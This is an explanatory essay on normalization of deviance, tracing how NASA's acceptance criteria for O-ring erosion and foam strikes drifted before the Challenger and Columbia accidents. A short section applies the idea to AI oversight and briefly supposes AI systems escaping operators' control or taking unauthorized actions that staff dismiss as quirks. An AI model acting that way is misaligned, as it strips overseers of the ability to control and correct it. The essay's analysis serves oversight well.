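# Normalization of deviance and drifting acceptance criteria in oversight organizations

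## What the term means and how approvals work

Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which an organization comes to accept a departure from its own standard because earlier departures did no visible harm. The idea comes from *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996, enlarged 2015), sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, hours after engineers had warned against it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven, and investigators found much the same pattern of decisions behind it. Writers on aviation safety have since adopted the term. It applies to any body that must decide whether a risky system may go ahead, including those that now oversee artificial intelligence (AI).

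### Mistake or misconduct

Vaughan had been looking for a case of an organization breaking rules. In an interview for Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that NASA seemed to fit, with "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind". The phrase echoes a standard model in research on corporate crime, the "amoral calculator" who breaks a rule if the gain would outweigh the likely penalty. Similarly, the public explanation of Challenger was that the shuttle programme needed frequent flights to earn money from commercial satellites, so managers under schedule pressure overrode the engineers' warning and gambled with seven lives.

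She tested that explanation by checking the three most controversial of the supposed rule violations against NASA's own procedures. She reports that all of them were "completely in accordance with NASA rules", in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She concluded in her book that there was "no intentional managerial wrongdoing, no rule violations, no conspiracy", as quoted in Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind normalisation of deviance* (2017).

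Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) describes how engineers and managers together gradually built up an understanding of the shuttle's boosters that let them carry on as if nothing were wrong, while evidence kept arriving that something was. Each time a booster came back damaged, they first treated the damage as a heightened risk, then analysed it and redefined it as normal and acceptable. No single decision looked reckless to the people making it. Production pressure still matters in Vaughan's account, but it influenced engineers as well as managers, by shaping what seemed reasonable before anybody weighed costs.

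The two accounts call for different remedies. The threat of punishment can deter a manager who knows he is breaking a rule, but it does little to deter one who believes that he is following the rules and that the launch will be safe. Vaughan accepts that some organizations knowingly trade harm for gain, but she notes that the criminologist Peter Grabosky found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two of the 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies that he examined.

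Popular usage has moved some way from this meaning. Psych Safety's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* correctly says that the term is not about rule-breaking as such, but then illustrates it with skipped checklists and silenced alarms. Columbia Magazine also defines it as deviation from safety protocols. A technician who skips a checklist knowingly departs from procedure, whereas the booster engineers did their checks, measured the damage, wrote it up and defended their conclusions to reviewers. The "deviance" was in the hardware, which behaved in ways its designers had not predicted, and an auditor looking for skipped steps would have missed most of it. Vaughan herself suggests that the same process may help people in other organizations slide into breaking rules, so the wider use has some basis. But it extends her finding and leaves out the point that should worry an overseer most,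 which is that people can follow a procedure as written and still approve the wrong thing.

### The parts that failed

The shuttle's crew rode in an orbiter, which launched attached to a large external fuel tank and two solid-fuel rocket boosters. The contractor Morton Thiokol built each booster in segments. Where two segments met, a primary and a secondary rubber O-ring kept the hot gas inside, and a layer of putty shielded the O-rings from the heat. On Challenger's last flight, after a freezing night, gas burned through one of these joints.

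The fuel tank held liquid hydrogen at minus 423 degrees Fahrenheit and liquid oxygen at minus 297. Without insulation, ice would have formed on the outside and broken off at launch, so the manufacturer covered the tank in foam, an inch or two thick over most of it. The foam sometimes came off too. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), parts of the orbiter's heat shield were so delicate that pressing lightly with a thumbnail left a mark. A piece of foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch, and the orbiter broke up while returning to Earth.

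In both cases the original standard allowed almost no damage or debris. Engineers had predicted no damage to the booster seals in flight, and the design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew or vehicle.

### One anomaly, from inspection to launch

An acceptance criterion is a stated condition that a system must meet before it may fly, be released or keep running. NASA had thousands of them and could check some only after a flight. Engineers had no readings from the O-rings during a flight, so they learned how the seals had performed when technicians took apart the recovered boosters.

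After the tenth shuttle flight, in early 1984, the inspection showed that hot gas had eaten 0.040 inches into a primary O-ring at one of the joints between segments. The flight had gone well, but the erosion was an anomaly, meaning behaviour outside what the design or the prediction allowed, whether or not it caused harm.

Somebody then had to classify the problem. Part of the classification was the component's existing grade, which NASA based on what would happen if the part failed. The Presidential Commission that President Reagan appointed to investigate the Challenger accident set out the grades in its report. "Criticality 1" meant that failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. "Criticality 1R" meant the same outcome, but only if a backup failed too. The joint between segments had been Criticality 1 since December 1982, so officially nobody could count on the second O-ring as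 a backup.

Someone could separately log the event as an In-Flight Anomaly, which required a particular NASA office to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. By the time of the Columbia accident, NASA also classified problems as "in family" if it had seen them before and believed it understood them, or "out of family" if they fell outside expected performance or past experience. It could then close a problem as an "accepted risk" or, with a more reassuring label, as "no safety-of-flight issue".

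On 8 March 1984, a briefing on the eroded O-ring presented a rationale for flying again. An analysis put the greatest possible erosion at 0.090 inches, and in a test, an O-ring with 0.095 inches cut away still held at three times the motor's pressure. The rationale was that the damage was tolerable if it could not get deeper than the seal could withstand. The Presidential Commission examined the records of these reviews and found that this was the first time anyone had described erosion as "acceptable".

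The rationale then had to pass the Flight Readiness Review, a tiered series of meetings that certified a shuttle as ready to launch. The Presidential Commission describes four levels, working upwards:

- Level IV: the contractors certify in writing that their own hardware is ready.
- Level III: NASA's project managers at its field centres review those certificates. For the boosters this meant the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, where the centre's director also heard the case.
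- Level II: the shuttle programme manager at the Johnson Space Center in Houston reviews all the elements of the shuttle.
- Level I: a senior official from NASA headquarters chairs the last full review, some ten days to two weeks before launch.

Reviewers from outside the project had the job of looking for flaws in the analysis at the meetings, and by Vaughan's account they did so aggressively. Their weakness was that they depended on the project's own engineers for the facts, a condition she calls structural secrecy.

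A booster board considered the eroded O-ring on 2 March, followed by the Shuttle Projects Office on 8 March, the Marshall director's board on 20 March and Level I on 27 March. At the Level I meeting, Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, was told to review the joint seals. The instruction was marked "Outside the Flight Readiness Review", so the next flight did not have to wait for an answer, and the shuttle flew on 6 April. The manager responsible for the booster motors also asked Thiokol to find out whether the erosion was acceptable and, if so, why, although it had already been accepted in the March briefings.

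A waiver, by contrast, is a formal decision to proceed although a requirement is not met. NASA required parts to be fail-safe, and any part that could not meet the requirement was classed as Criticality 1 and needed a waiver before it could fly. Level I signed the waiver for the booster joint on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. The requirement remained in force, and the joint flew without meeting it. To an outsider, "waiving" a safety requirement sounds like dismissing it, and Aerossurance gives this as a case where members of the Commission misunderstood what NASA people were telling them. Within the agency, a waiver was a controlled procedure that required a signature, but it only recorded that somebody had accepted the risk and did not make the joint any stronger.

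Vaughan's claim that nobody broke the rules is harder to defend for the summer of 1985. After a worse case of erosion, Marshall placed a launch constraint on the boosters, meaning that the safety problem was serious enough to justify not launching. Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission cites a NASA document that required project offices to inform Level II of launch constraints, and it found that nobody outside Marshall had been notified of this one. The Commission also found that NASA's reporting requirements were scattered over many documents, with little agreement about which applied when, so the failure to report may have been in good faith. Vaughan's claim fits Columbia even less well. In *System Effects*, a later chapter on both accidents, she repeats the Columbia investigators' finding that an informal chain of command had operated outside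 the organization's rules.

Perfect rule-following is therefore probably better treated as Vaughan's claim about one case than as part of the definition. In both accidents, though, people at NASA knew about the damage, and those who kept approving flights sincerely believed it was safe to fly.

### What can drift

An acceptance criterion can loosen in three places, and it helps to keep them apart.

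The limit itself is the most obvious thing that can drift. Engineers at first expected no erosion of the space shuttle's O-rings, but by March 1984 they were working with a ceiling of 0.090 inches.

A limit can also stay the same while people accept weaker evidence that it has been met. When a piece of foam measuring 19 by 12 inches came off the tank on the seventh shuttle flight, NASA logged an In-Flight Anomaly, as it should have. Managers then closed it because technicians had repaired the orbiter's heat shield, accepting proof that the damage could be repaired in place of proof that it would not happen again. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found nothing in the readiness paperwork about correcting the cause of the damage, the foam loss.

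When NASA categorised anomalies, its definition of "in family" let an out-of-limits problem qualify if it had happened before and the programme approved. A second occurrence could therefore be put in a milder category than the first because the problem had happened before. The Presidential Commission's explanation of "anomaly" has a little of the same problem, since it covers "unexplained departures from past experience", and past experience grows with every flight.

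These can change independently. The written requirement that the tank shed no dangerous debris was as strict when Columbia launched as it had been at the start. Anyone who audited only the limit would have found no change, even though the evidence and the category had both changed considerably.

Some changes to a limit are justified. The shuttle was a new kind of machine, the first estimates were partly guesswork, and engineers are supposed to revise a limit when they learn something. Learning why a seal erodes and what stops the erosion is a good reason to change the limit. The safe return of the last flight is a much weaker reason. By Vaughan's account, the booster group knew that the joints were working but didn't understand why.

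### The overseers of AI

AI has a loose collection of overseers and no equivalent of the Flight Readiness Review. An overseer here is any person or body, inside or outside a company, whose job is to check those who build or operate a system and stop them if necessary. Some are inside the developers, such as the Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI's board set up in 2024. Others are outside evaluators like METR, a non-profit that tests what new models can do. Governments have set up technical institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which examines models with the developers' cooperation but cannot forbid a release. Regulators have legal powers, as the European Commission's AI Office does under the European Union's AI Act.

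A company's safety framework is the nearest thing to a written acceptance criterion. It is a published policy stating which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A framework might commit a company to stronger security once a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon.

Much of the concern behind these policies is about human control of AI. AI delegation means handing an AI system decisions or actions that people previously took or checked. A programmer who once read every line an AI tool wrote, and now approves its work in batches, has delegated more than before. Loss of human control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop what AI systems do. It could happen suddenly, if a system escaped its operators' control, or gradually, through a long series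 of delegations that each seemed to work.

AI companies can also loosen their limits, evidence and categories. A company might raise the threshold at which a safeguard applies, or keep the threshold but accept a weaker test as proof that a model falls below it. Its staff might also classify a model's unauthorized action as a familiar quirk when they would have investigated it a year earlier. The last two changes may be harder to catch in AI than they were at NASA. Engineers could measure the depth of O-ring damage in thousandths of an inch, but there is no comparable way to measure how much control people still have over AI.

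## How O-ring damage became acceptable before Challenger

The first warning about the booster joints came in September 1977, more than three years before the shuttle first flew. Morton Thiokol had modelled its boosters on the Titan III, an Air Force rocket with an excellent record. Each steel segment ended in a tongue that fitted into a groove on the next. The Titan had one O-ring in each joint, and tightly fitting insulation kept most of the hot gas away from it. Thiokol relied on putty instead, let the O-rings take the pressure, and added a second O-ring as a backup. NASA's selection officials praised the double seal when they chose the company. According to the Presidential Commission, the second O-ring also required a longer tongue, which bent more easily.

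### The joint that opened

To test the strength of the steel case, engineers filled it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. They expected the pressure to push the tongue and groove together and squeeze the O-rings tighter. Instead the two parts bent away from each other, and the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inches at the primary O-ring. Engineers called this joint rotation. It affected the secondary O-ring even more, because that ring could lose contact with the metal and fail as a backup.

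Thiokol did not think the leaks in its pressure tests revealed a design flaw, according to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of the Marshall Space Flight Center. The company had put the same case and O-rings through 20 pressure cycles, and the seals leaked only in the last few. Its engineers blamed the repetition and argued that careful assembly, with thin metal shims to tighten the fit, would prevent leaks in flight.

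Some of Marshall's engineers disagreed. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable" and that redesigning the tongue was the best long-term fix. He then drafted two memos that his superior, John Miller, signed. The first, in January 1978, warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The second, a year later, called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable" and reported that the secondary O-ring had come away from its sealing surface in tests. The Presidential Commission found no reply to either. In February 1979 Ray took the measurements to two O-ring manufacturers. One told him the gap was larger than any in its experience and suggested a different type of seal.

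Marshall's managers had understandable reasons for siding with Thiokol. Thiokol knew solid-fuel rockets better than Marshall, which specialised in liquid-fuelled ones. The company had also begun test-firing complete motors on the ground, repeatedly without a leak. But *The Challenger Accident* notes that before these firings, engineers crawled inside the assembled motors and packed extra putty into any gaps. This gave the tested joints more protection than the joints on flight motors would have.

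At this stage, managers changed the evidence they accepted rather than the requirements. The contract still required the O-rings to seal by compression and Thiokol to be able to verify every seal. The pressure tests had gone badly on both counts, and managers accepted successful firings instead. The objectors adapted too. They never recommended grounding the boosters, and Ben Powers, a propulsion engineer at Marshall, recalled that after repeated refusals "we just accepted" that the joint would not change.

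### A backup on paper

In 1980 a NASA committee reviewing the shuttle's fitness to fly asked for more tests of the joint, including firings at temperatures from 40 to 90 degrees Fahrenheit and a burst test with one O-ring removed. The shuttle programme replied that tests already finished or under way met the intent of the request, and the committee did not pursue it further. That November, before the shuttle's first flight, NASA graded the joint Criticality 1R, the grade for parts with a working backup, even though it wrote in the same entry that nobody could verify the backup once the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum pressure. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager at the time of the accident, told the Presidential Commission that, based on the wording, he would have graded the joint Criticality 1, the more severe category.

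The first O-ring damage in flight occurred on the second shuttle mission, in November 1981. Hot gas eroded 0.053 inches of a primary O-ring in a field joint, one of the joints between booster segments that crews assembled at the launch site. This was the deepest erosion ever found in a field joint on a recovered booster. Engineers blamed a hole in the putty and planned to refrigerate the putty before assembly. Marshall notified headquarters, according to *The Challenger Accident*, but left the damage out of the top-level Flight Readiness Review for the next mission and out of its own problem-tracking system.

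The burn should have been formally treated as an anomaly, because nobody had predicted it and the part's failure could kill the crew. Because the worst field-joint erosion had come so early, engineers could truthfully describe the erosion in those joints on every later flight as within their experience.

In 1982 new pressure tests finally convinced Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the backup O-ring, and in December they changed the joint's grade from Criticality 1R to the stricter Criticality 1. It was unusual for the category to be tightened, but most people still believed the backup would work. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the justification for keeping the joint, told the Presidential Commission, "I thought it was already 1R". Lawrence Mulloy and his predecessor at the booster project, George Hardy, thought the second O-ring would work unless an unlucky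 combination of part sizes left the joint loose. The new entry did not limit the problem to loose joints. Thiokol and Marshall both had tracking documents that still listed the joint as 1R long afterwards.

The new grade also made the waiver of March 1983 necessary. Michael Weeks, the headquarters official who signed it, said that people in the programme saw the boosters as "one of the least worrisome things" they had. Aldrich and a colleague told investigators that NASA approved the waiver so that the sixth flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied this. The written justification for flying without a dependable backup was that the primary O-ring could seal the joint alone, as the Titan's did. That reasoning depended on the primary O-ring staying in good condition.

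### From no erosion to a ceiling

Two changes in 1983 and 1984 made burns much more common. The putty's manufacturer stopped making it, and the replacement was harder to pack and gave less protection. Engineers also raised the pressure of the leak check, in which they pumped gas between the two O-rings to test the seal. At low pressure the putty could hide a bad seal, so they raised the pressure from 50 pounds per square inch to 100 and then to 200. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and at ignition those holes directed jets of hot gas at the O-rings.

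The Presidential Commission compared O-ring damage with the pressure used in the leak check. In the first nine flights, before the field joints routinely got the 200-pound check, only one field joint showed damage. Afterwards, more than half the missions had such damage. At the joints where the nozzle met the motor, 12 percent of flights had damage when the check used 50 pounds, 56 percent at 100 and 88 percent at 200. Mulloy and Thiokol's engineers knew that the check made holes in the putty. They kept the higher pressure because without it they could not be sure that the O-rings would seal.

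After the tenth flight, in February 1984, the erosion limit rose from zero to 0.090 inches. The test behind the new limit had gone only to 0.095 inches, so the margin was about 5 percent. Mulloy later told the Presidential Commission that the margin had been wide. He divided 0.125 inches, the cut that O-rings had survived in other tests, by the 0.053 inches of erosion from the second flight, and got a factor of about two and a half. Alton Keel, the Commission's executive director, replied that the reviews had relied on 0.090 and 0.095.

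Mulloy compared the strength of the seal with the worst damage anyone had seen in a field joint, while Keel compared it with the worst damage that the analysis predicted. If engineers do not understand what causes the damage, they cannot reliably infer from past cases how bad it could get.

George Morefield, chief engineer at United Space Boosters, attended the March 1984 briefing and wrote to Mulloy the next day. He said that more than a thousand Titan joints had flown without a failure, and that he thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail. Headquarters had ordered a review of the seals by 30 May 1984. Marshall and Thiokol completed it on 19 August 1985, eight flights after the deadline.

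### How each acceptance became the next standard

Vaughan's book describes a cycle of five steps. Engineers find a signal of potential danger, somebody officially acknowledges the danger, engineers review the evidence, officials accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. At the next signal, reviewers compared the new damage with what they had accepted last time, when they should have compared it with the original expectation of no damage. Because people kept resetting the standard to match recent experience, a slow change never looked large.

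The cycle is easiest to see in the three most important rounds, set out here from the Commission's account.

| Step | After the 10th flight (February 1984) | After the 15th flight (January 1985) | After the 17th flight (April 1985) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Erosion of primary O-rings | Hot gas past primary O-rings, heat on a secondary | A nozzle primary that never sealed, erosion of its secondary |
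| Acknowledgement | Problem report | Urgent request for a full history of erosion | Launch constraint |
| Review | Worst case of 0.090 inches against a test at 0.095 | Damage within experience, cold weather a rare event | Weak leak check to blame, higher pressure as the cure |
| Acceptance | Fly, with some erosion possible | "Acceptable risk", citing the 1984 review | Constraint waived |
| Next launch | 6 April 1984 | 12 April 1985 | 29 July 1985 |
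| New standard | Erosion is tolerable below a ceiling | Gas past the primary is tolerable if the secondary holds | Erosion of the secondary is tolerable too |

The January 1985 launch best shows how O-ring damage became acceptable. The O-rings were at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, colder than on any earlier launch. On previous flights, a jet of gas had usually burned an O-ring that had already sealed. This time gas got past the O-rings before they had sealed, which caused faster and more dangerous erosion. Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's O-ring specialist, found the grease between the two O-rings blackened "just like coal".

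Mulloy took this seriously enough to order a review of every earlier case. Thiokol's engineers reported that cold had made the leak more likely and that it could happen again, but still concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". They attributed the cold to the worst temperature change in Florida's history. According to *The Challenger Accident*, they even took the damage to the secondary O-ring as proof that the joint had a working backup.

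Their analysis ran to 18 pages, but at the top-level review on 21 February it was a single chart that left out temperature and listed the risk as acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy". The chart's supporting reference was the March 1984 review, so an earlier acceptance served as evidence for this one.

NASA had officially stopped counting on the second O-ring in December 1982, and had justified flying by arguing that the first would seal alone. Yet reviewers were now citing redundancy to accept damage to the first, because they believed the second would hold.

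In *System Effects*, Vaughan points to the pattern in which the signals arrived to explain why the damage did not alarm anyone enough to stop the flights. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with O-ring damage was followed by one with little or no damage, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to repeat. Eventually, the signals became routine.

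The Commission's flight table fits this account well. The twelfth flight, in August 1984, had damage, and the next two had none. The launch after those, in January 1985, took place in cold that Thiokol treated as freak weather. Of the 15 flights from February 1984 until Challenger's last launch, 12 had erosion, heat damage or escaping gas at one or more seals, and by then engineers expected to find damage.

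### The launch constraint

In June 1985 technicians took apart a nozzle joint from the shuttle's seventeenth flight. Gas had eroded the primary O-ring, which was about a quarter of an inch thick, by 0.171 inches and the secondary by 0.032 inches. Thiokol's latest model had predicted a maximum of 0.070 inches. Mulloy and the problem committee at Marshall responded by imposing a launch constraint. Mulloy later explained to the Presidential Commission that the earlier ceiling of 0.090 inches applied only to a primary O-ring that had sealed, and this one never had.

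Under Marshall's rule, from a 1980 memo, a serious open problem blocked launches until somebody had fixed it or could give good reason to conclude that it would not happen on the next flight. The engineers thought this failure had happened because a leak check at 100 pounds missed a bad O-ring, and that a check at 200 pounds would catch one. Mulloy issued his six waivers on that basis.

Mulloy applied a looser test than the rule required. At a hearing on 2 May 1986, he told the Presidential Commission that the constraint was meant to ensure "we were staying within our test experience base". He also acknowledged that NASA had flown knowing the same type of damage might recur. The 1980 rule still required evidence that the problem would not happen again, but reviewers had come to accept evidence that it would be no worse than before. Mulloy could reply, though, that the stronger leak check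 had dealt with the specific fault.

The constraint was also limited to the nozzle joint, where the damage had occurred. The entry for the field joints, one of which later failed and destroyed Challenger, still listed no constraint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why. She said that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joint should have been suspect too. He answered that he hadn't really thought about it, and that a damaged secondary O-ring had seemed new and more serious.

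That summer some of Thiokol's engineers changed their minds. The company had tested how well the O-rings sprang back to fill a gap. At 100 degrees the rubber stayed in contact with the metal, at 75 it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 it had not recovered when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering that a similar failure in a field joint could kill the crew, and he asked for a dedicated team. Thiokol set one up, but only five of the company's 2,500 engineers worked on it full time, and by October team members were complaining that paperwork and lack of support were delaying their work.

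On 19 August Marshall and Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters. They listed the earlier damage, called the lack of a good backup in the field joint "most critical", and advised that it was safe to keep flying while they worked on a new design. The shuttle flew eight days later. The Presidential Commission thought the damage history they presented was detailed enough that headquarters should have required a fix before that launch.

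By the end of the year, what counted as an anomaly had also shifted. The twenty-third flight came back with erosion at both nozzle joints, yet on 11 December Mulloy told headquarters that the flight had no anomalies, according to *The Challenger Accident*. He later explained that NASA had accepted and even expected erosion, so it no longer counted as an anomaly to resolve before the next flight.

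Around the same time, Marshall's director of engineering wanted old problem reports closed. Brian Russell of Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring reports, although his colleagues were still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked him why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, staff at Marshall marked the problem closed. Mulloy called this a clerical error, but as a result nobody flagged an open constraint in the final reviews for Challenger.

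### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida could fall to 18 degrees overnight. They spent the next few hours preparing charts, which they presented by telephone that evening to NASA managers at Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center. The engineers argued that cold would stiffen the O-rings and make them slower to seal. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching unless the O-rings were at least 53 degrees, the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown.

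The engineers were now arguing against launch from the same past experience that managers had used for two years to justify flying. Marshall's managers did not accept this argument. Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he added that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. He objected that NASA had no launch rule about joint temperature, and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights.

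The engineers were convinced, but their evidence was limited. The January 1985 flight supported their concern, but gas had also got past an O-ring at 75 degrees that October. Nobody had compared damage with temperature across all the flights, which would have made a much stronger case. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't.

Thiokol then asked for a private discussion, which lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that the managers were no longer listening. By Boisjoly's account, senior vice president Jerald Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four executives decided among themselves to recommend a launch. When the call resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

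The burden of proof had shifted. In a Flight Readiness Review, the contractor had to show that its hardware was ready. Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission that on the night before the launch it was up to the engineers "to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Lund similarly said they had tried to prove that the motor would fail and could not. Mulloy denied that the burden had shifted. He thought the risk was essentially the one NASA had been taking since it first saw erosion.

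Mulloy's view follows from the earlier approvals. Thiokol had certified in February 1985 that leaks like those on the cold flight were acceptable, so its engineers now had to show that a still colder launch was different in kind. They could not show this without the numbers. The original standard of no damage had long since dropped out of the discussion.

One written limit, however, might have stopped the launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, understood that the motor was qualified only for 40 to 90 degrees. Mulloy answered that this range referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much propellant would cool by only a few degrees even after several hours in air at 100 below zero. Under Mulloy's interpretation, the limit still applied, but cold O-rings could hardly ever put a launch outside it.

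### Communication, power or culture

The Presidential Commission concluded that the decision to launch was flawed, largely because of poor communication. This convincingly explains the night before the launch. Mulloy considered the matter settled at his level, and neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the headquarters official who chaired the final review, heard about the argument. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched below 53 degrees if he had known. The Commission also explains well why the shrinking reports and the unreported constraint mattered.

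Poor communication explains less about the years before the accident. Headquarters heard about erosion in March 1984 and approved the next flight. It received a much fuller account in August 1985 and let flights continue. *The Challenger Accident* argues that Marshall kept quiet because it was confident in the joint, not because it was conspiring to hide a danger. The chapter deliberately presents the Marshall staff's side, so it deserves some caution, but the Commission also found that neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers thought the risk critical. Better communication would mostly have passed on their belief that the joint was safe.

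The sociologist Charles Perrow thought Vaughan gave too much weight to culture and too little to power. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, he interpreted Challenger as a case of managers under production pressure overriding engineers. A good deal of evidence supports him. *The Challenger Accident* reports that Thiokol could earn up to 14 percent of the contract's value for saving money and delivering on time, but at most 1 percent for its safety record. Thiokol faced a large penalty for a lost mission but none for damaged O-rings. In late December 1985, NASA also published rules for finding a second supplier of boosters, which threatened Thiokol's monopoly just as its contract came up for renewal.

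The Commission found that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice "to accommodate a major customer". Power also played a part inside Marshall, where Ben Powers told his boss that he opposed the launch. When his boss did not pass this on, Powers took it no further because "you don't override your chain of command". Vaughan's later work pays more attention to power. *System Effects* criticises the Commission for failing to mention how managers' power over engineers stifled their input.

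Boisjoly and McDonald provide most of the evidence for a harsher reading, in which managers heard a clear warning and knowingly set it aside. McDonald comes closest to alleging a broken rule, because he believed that launching below the motor's qualified range violated the launch criteria. Some other facts also fit this reading. Marshall apparently had Thiokol remove from the conclusions of the August 1985 briefing a sentence saying that cold made the sealing problem worse. After the private discussion, Thiokol's managers did not tell Marshall that their engineers still objected. Several Thiokol officials later denied knowing about the launch constraint, although the company's letters cited the number of the report that contained it.

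Still, these facts don't show that anybody expected the joint to fail. Mulloy himself imposed the constraint and demanded the full history of erosion in January 1985, which would be odd behaviour for someone trying to hide the problem. Even Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission that managers had the right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide. He said they had made "a very tough decision", one he disagreed with.

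Vaughan's account best explains the long period before that night, and some of the strongest evidence for it comes from Boisjoly, the launch's fiercest opponent. He wrote in a July 1985 memo that the "mistakenly accepted position" had been to fly without fear of failure while looking for a fix. He later testified that the backup O-ring's performance in the first fraction of a second after ignition had been his "comfort basis" for flying in normal conditions. Thiokol's engineers wrote the justifications for accepting erosion in 1984 and early 1985, and they were not passing on orders they privately thought reckless. Power explains much better than Vaughan's account why the repair went so slowly in late 1985 and why four executives could overrule their specialists in half an hour.

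The testimony of Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, fits both Vaughan's and Perrow's accounts. He said that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to Marshall, its customer. Marshall had reversed these roles, and Lund said he realised this only several days later.

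## How foam strikes became acceptable before Columbia

NASA's original specifications for the shuttle prohibited the kind of debris that eventually destroyed Columbia. One rule banned dangerous debris in general, and another banned all debris from the most critical part of the fuel tank, except material that the heat of ascent would normally wear away. Designers assumed that only tiny pieces would hit the orbiter, so its heat shield had to withstand impacts of no more than 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a paper clip dropped from a table.

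NASA failed to meet these requirements on the shuttle's first flight, which Columbia made in April 1981. Afterwards, technicians had to replace more than 300 of the orbiter's heat-shield tiles. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, engineers said they would have had a hard time clearing the orbiter for launch if they had known how much debris the tank would shed.

### How often the tank shed foam

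Debris hit the orbiter on all 113 missions. NASA had usable pictures for 79 of them, and 65 of those showed the tank losing foam. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 pits in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across. Ice and bits of launch-pad hardware caused some of this damage, but the Board concluded that foam probably caused most of it.

Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a hand-sculpted foam wedge near the struts that held the orbiter's nose to the tank. Pictures from 72 missions were good enough to check this ramp, and they showed that it had lost foam on seven, or about 10 percent. NASA noticed two of these losses only after the Board asked it to review old images. If the same rate applied to the 41 missions without good pictures, the ramp lost foam on about four of them without anyone knowing.

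In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback calculated that tile failure would destroy an orbiter on about one mission in 1,000, with debris accounting for about 40 percent of that risk. NASA wrote to them that their work was important, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the agency never made full use of it.

### From danger to maintenance

In 1986 Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, told the Presidential Commission about foam damage to show how carefully NASA managed risk. He said that large pieces of foam had come off a series of four or five tanks and badly damaged one orbiter. NASA used a camera on the next flight to confirm the cause, he said, and then discussed with the orbiter's contractor which repairs would be acceptable, because it wanted to keep launching. Aldrich took the danger seriously, but the discussion he described was already about repairs.

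NASA staff later sorted such problems into "in family" and "out of family", and closed many of them under one of two labels. The Board defines an "accepted risk" as a known threat that NASA could not completely eliminate but was willing to tolerate, and whose cause it considered unlikely to recur. It defines "no safety-of-flight issue" as a known and understood condition that did not threaten the crew or vehicle.

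These two labels contradict each other, since one admits a danger and the other denies it. Neither fits foam if read strictly. The tank shed foam on most flights, so nobody could call the cause unlikely to recur, and when Columbia was lost, NASA was still studying why the foam came off.

The closest call before 2003 came in December 1988, when debris from the nose cap of a booster hit the orbiter Atlantis. Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the orbiter's robotic arm, and the commander, Robert Gibson, later said that Atlantis looked as if someone had blasted it with a shotgun. After landing, technicians counted 707 marks, 298 of them more than an inch across. One tile had come off. By luck, a thick aluminium plate lay under that spot, and Gibson told the Board that without it the heat might have burned through.

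NASA responded to this near miss by changing the material on the nose cap. The team that investigated the flight also recommended redesigning parts to eliminate sources of debris, and observed that better records would make trends in tile damage easier to see. The Board found that NASA did not improve its monitoring.

In 1990, managers began to call foam a "turnaround" issue, meaning one to be handled by repairs between flights. They still logged foam losses as In-Flight Anomalies, and engineers kept trying to fix the foam, for example by drilling small holes to let trapped gas escape. But in March 1992, for the first time, a shuttle launched while a foam anomaly from the previous flight was still open. It returned with two gouges in the hard carbon panels on the front edge of its right wing. NASA closed the case of the gouges as "unexplained" but most likely caused by debris in orbit, although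 its safety office was still raising concerns two days before the next launch.

That June, a piece of foam measuring about 26 by 10 inches broke off the left bipod ramp and made a gouge nine inches long, the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. The Integration Office at the Johnson Space Center and the tank project at Marshall each opened an anomaly for it. The Integration Office closed its anomaly by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", while the tank project closed its own by saying foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue". Nobody had to resolve the disagreement, because either classification allowed the next shuttle to fly.

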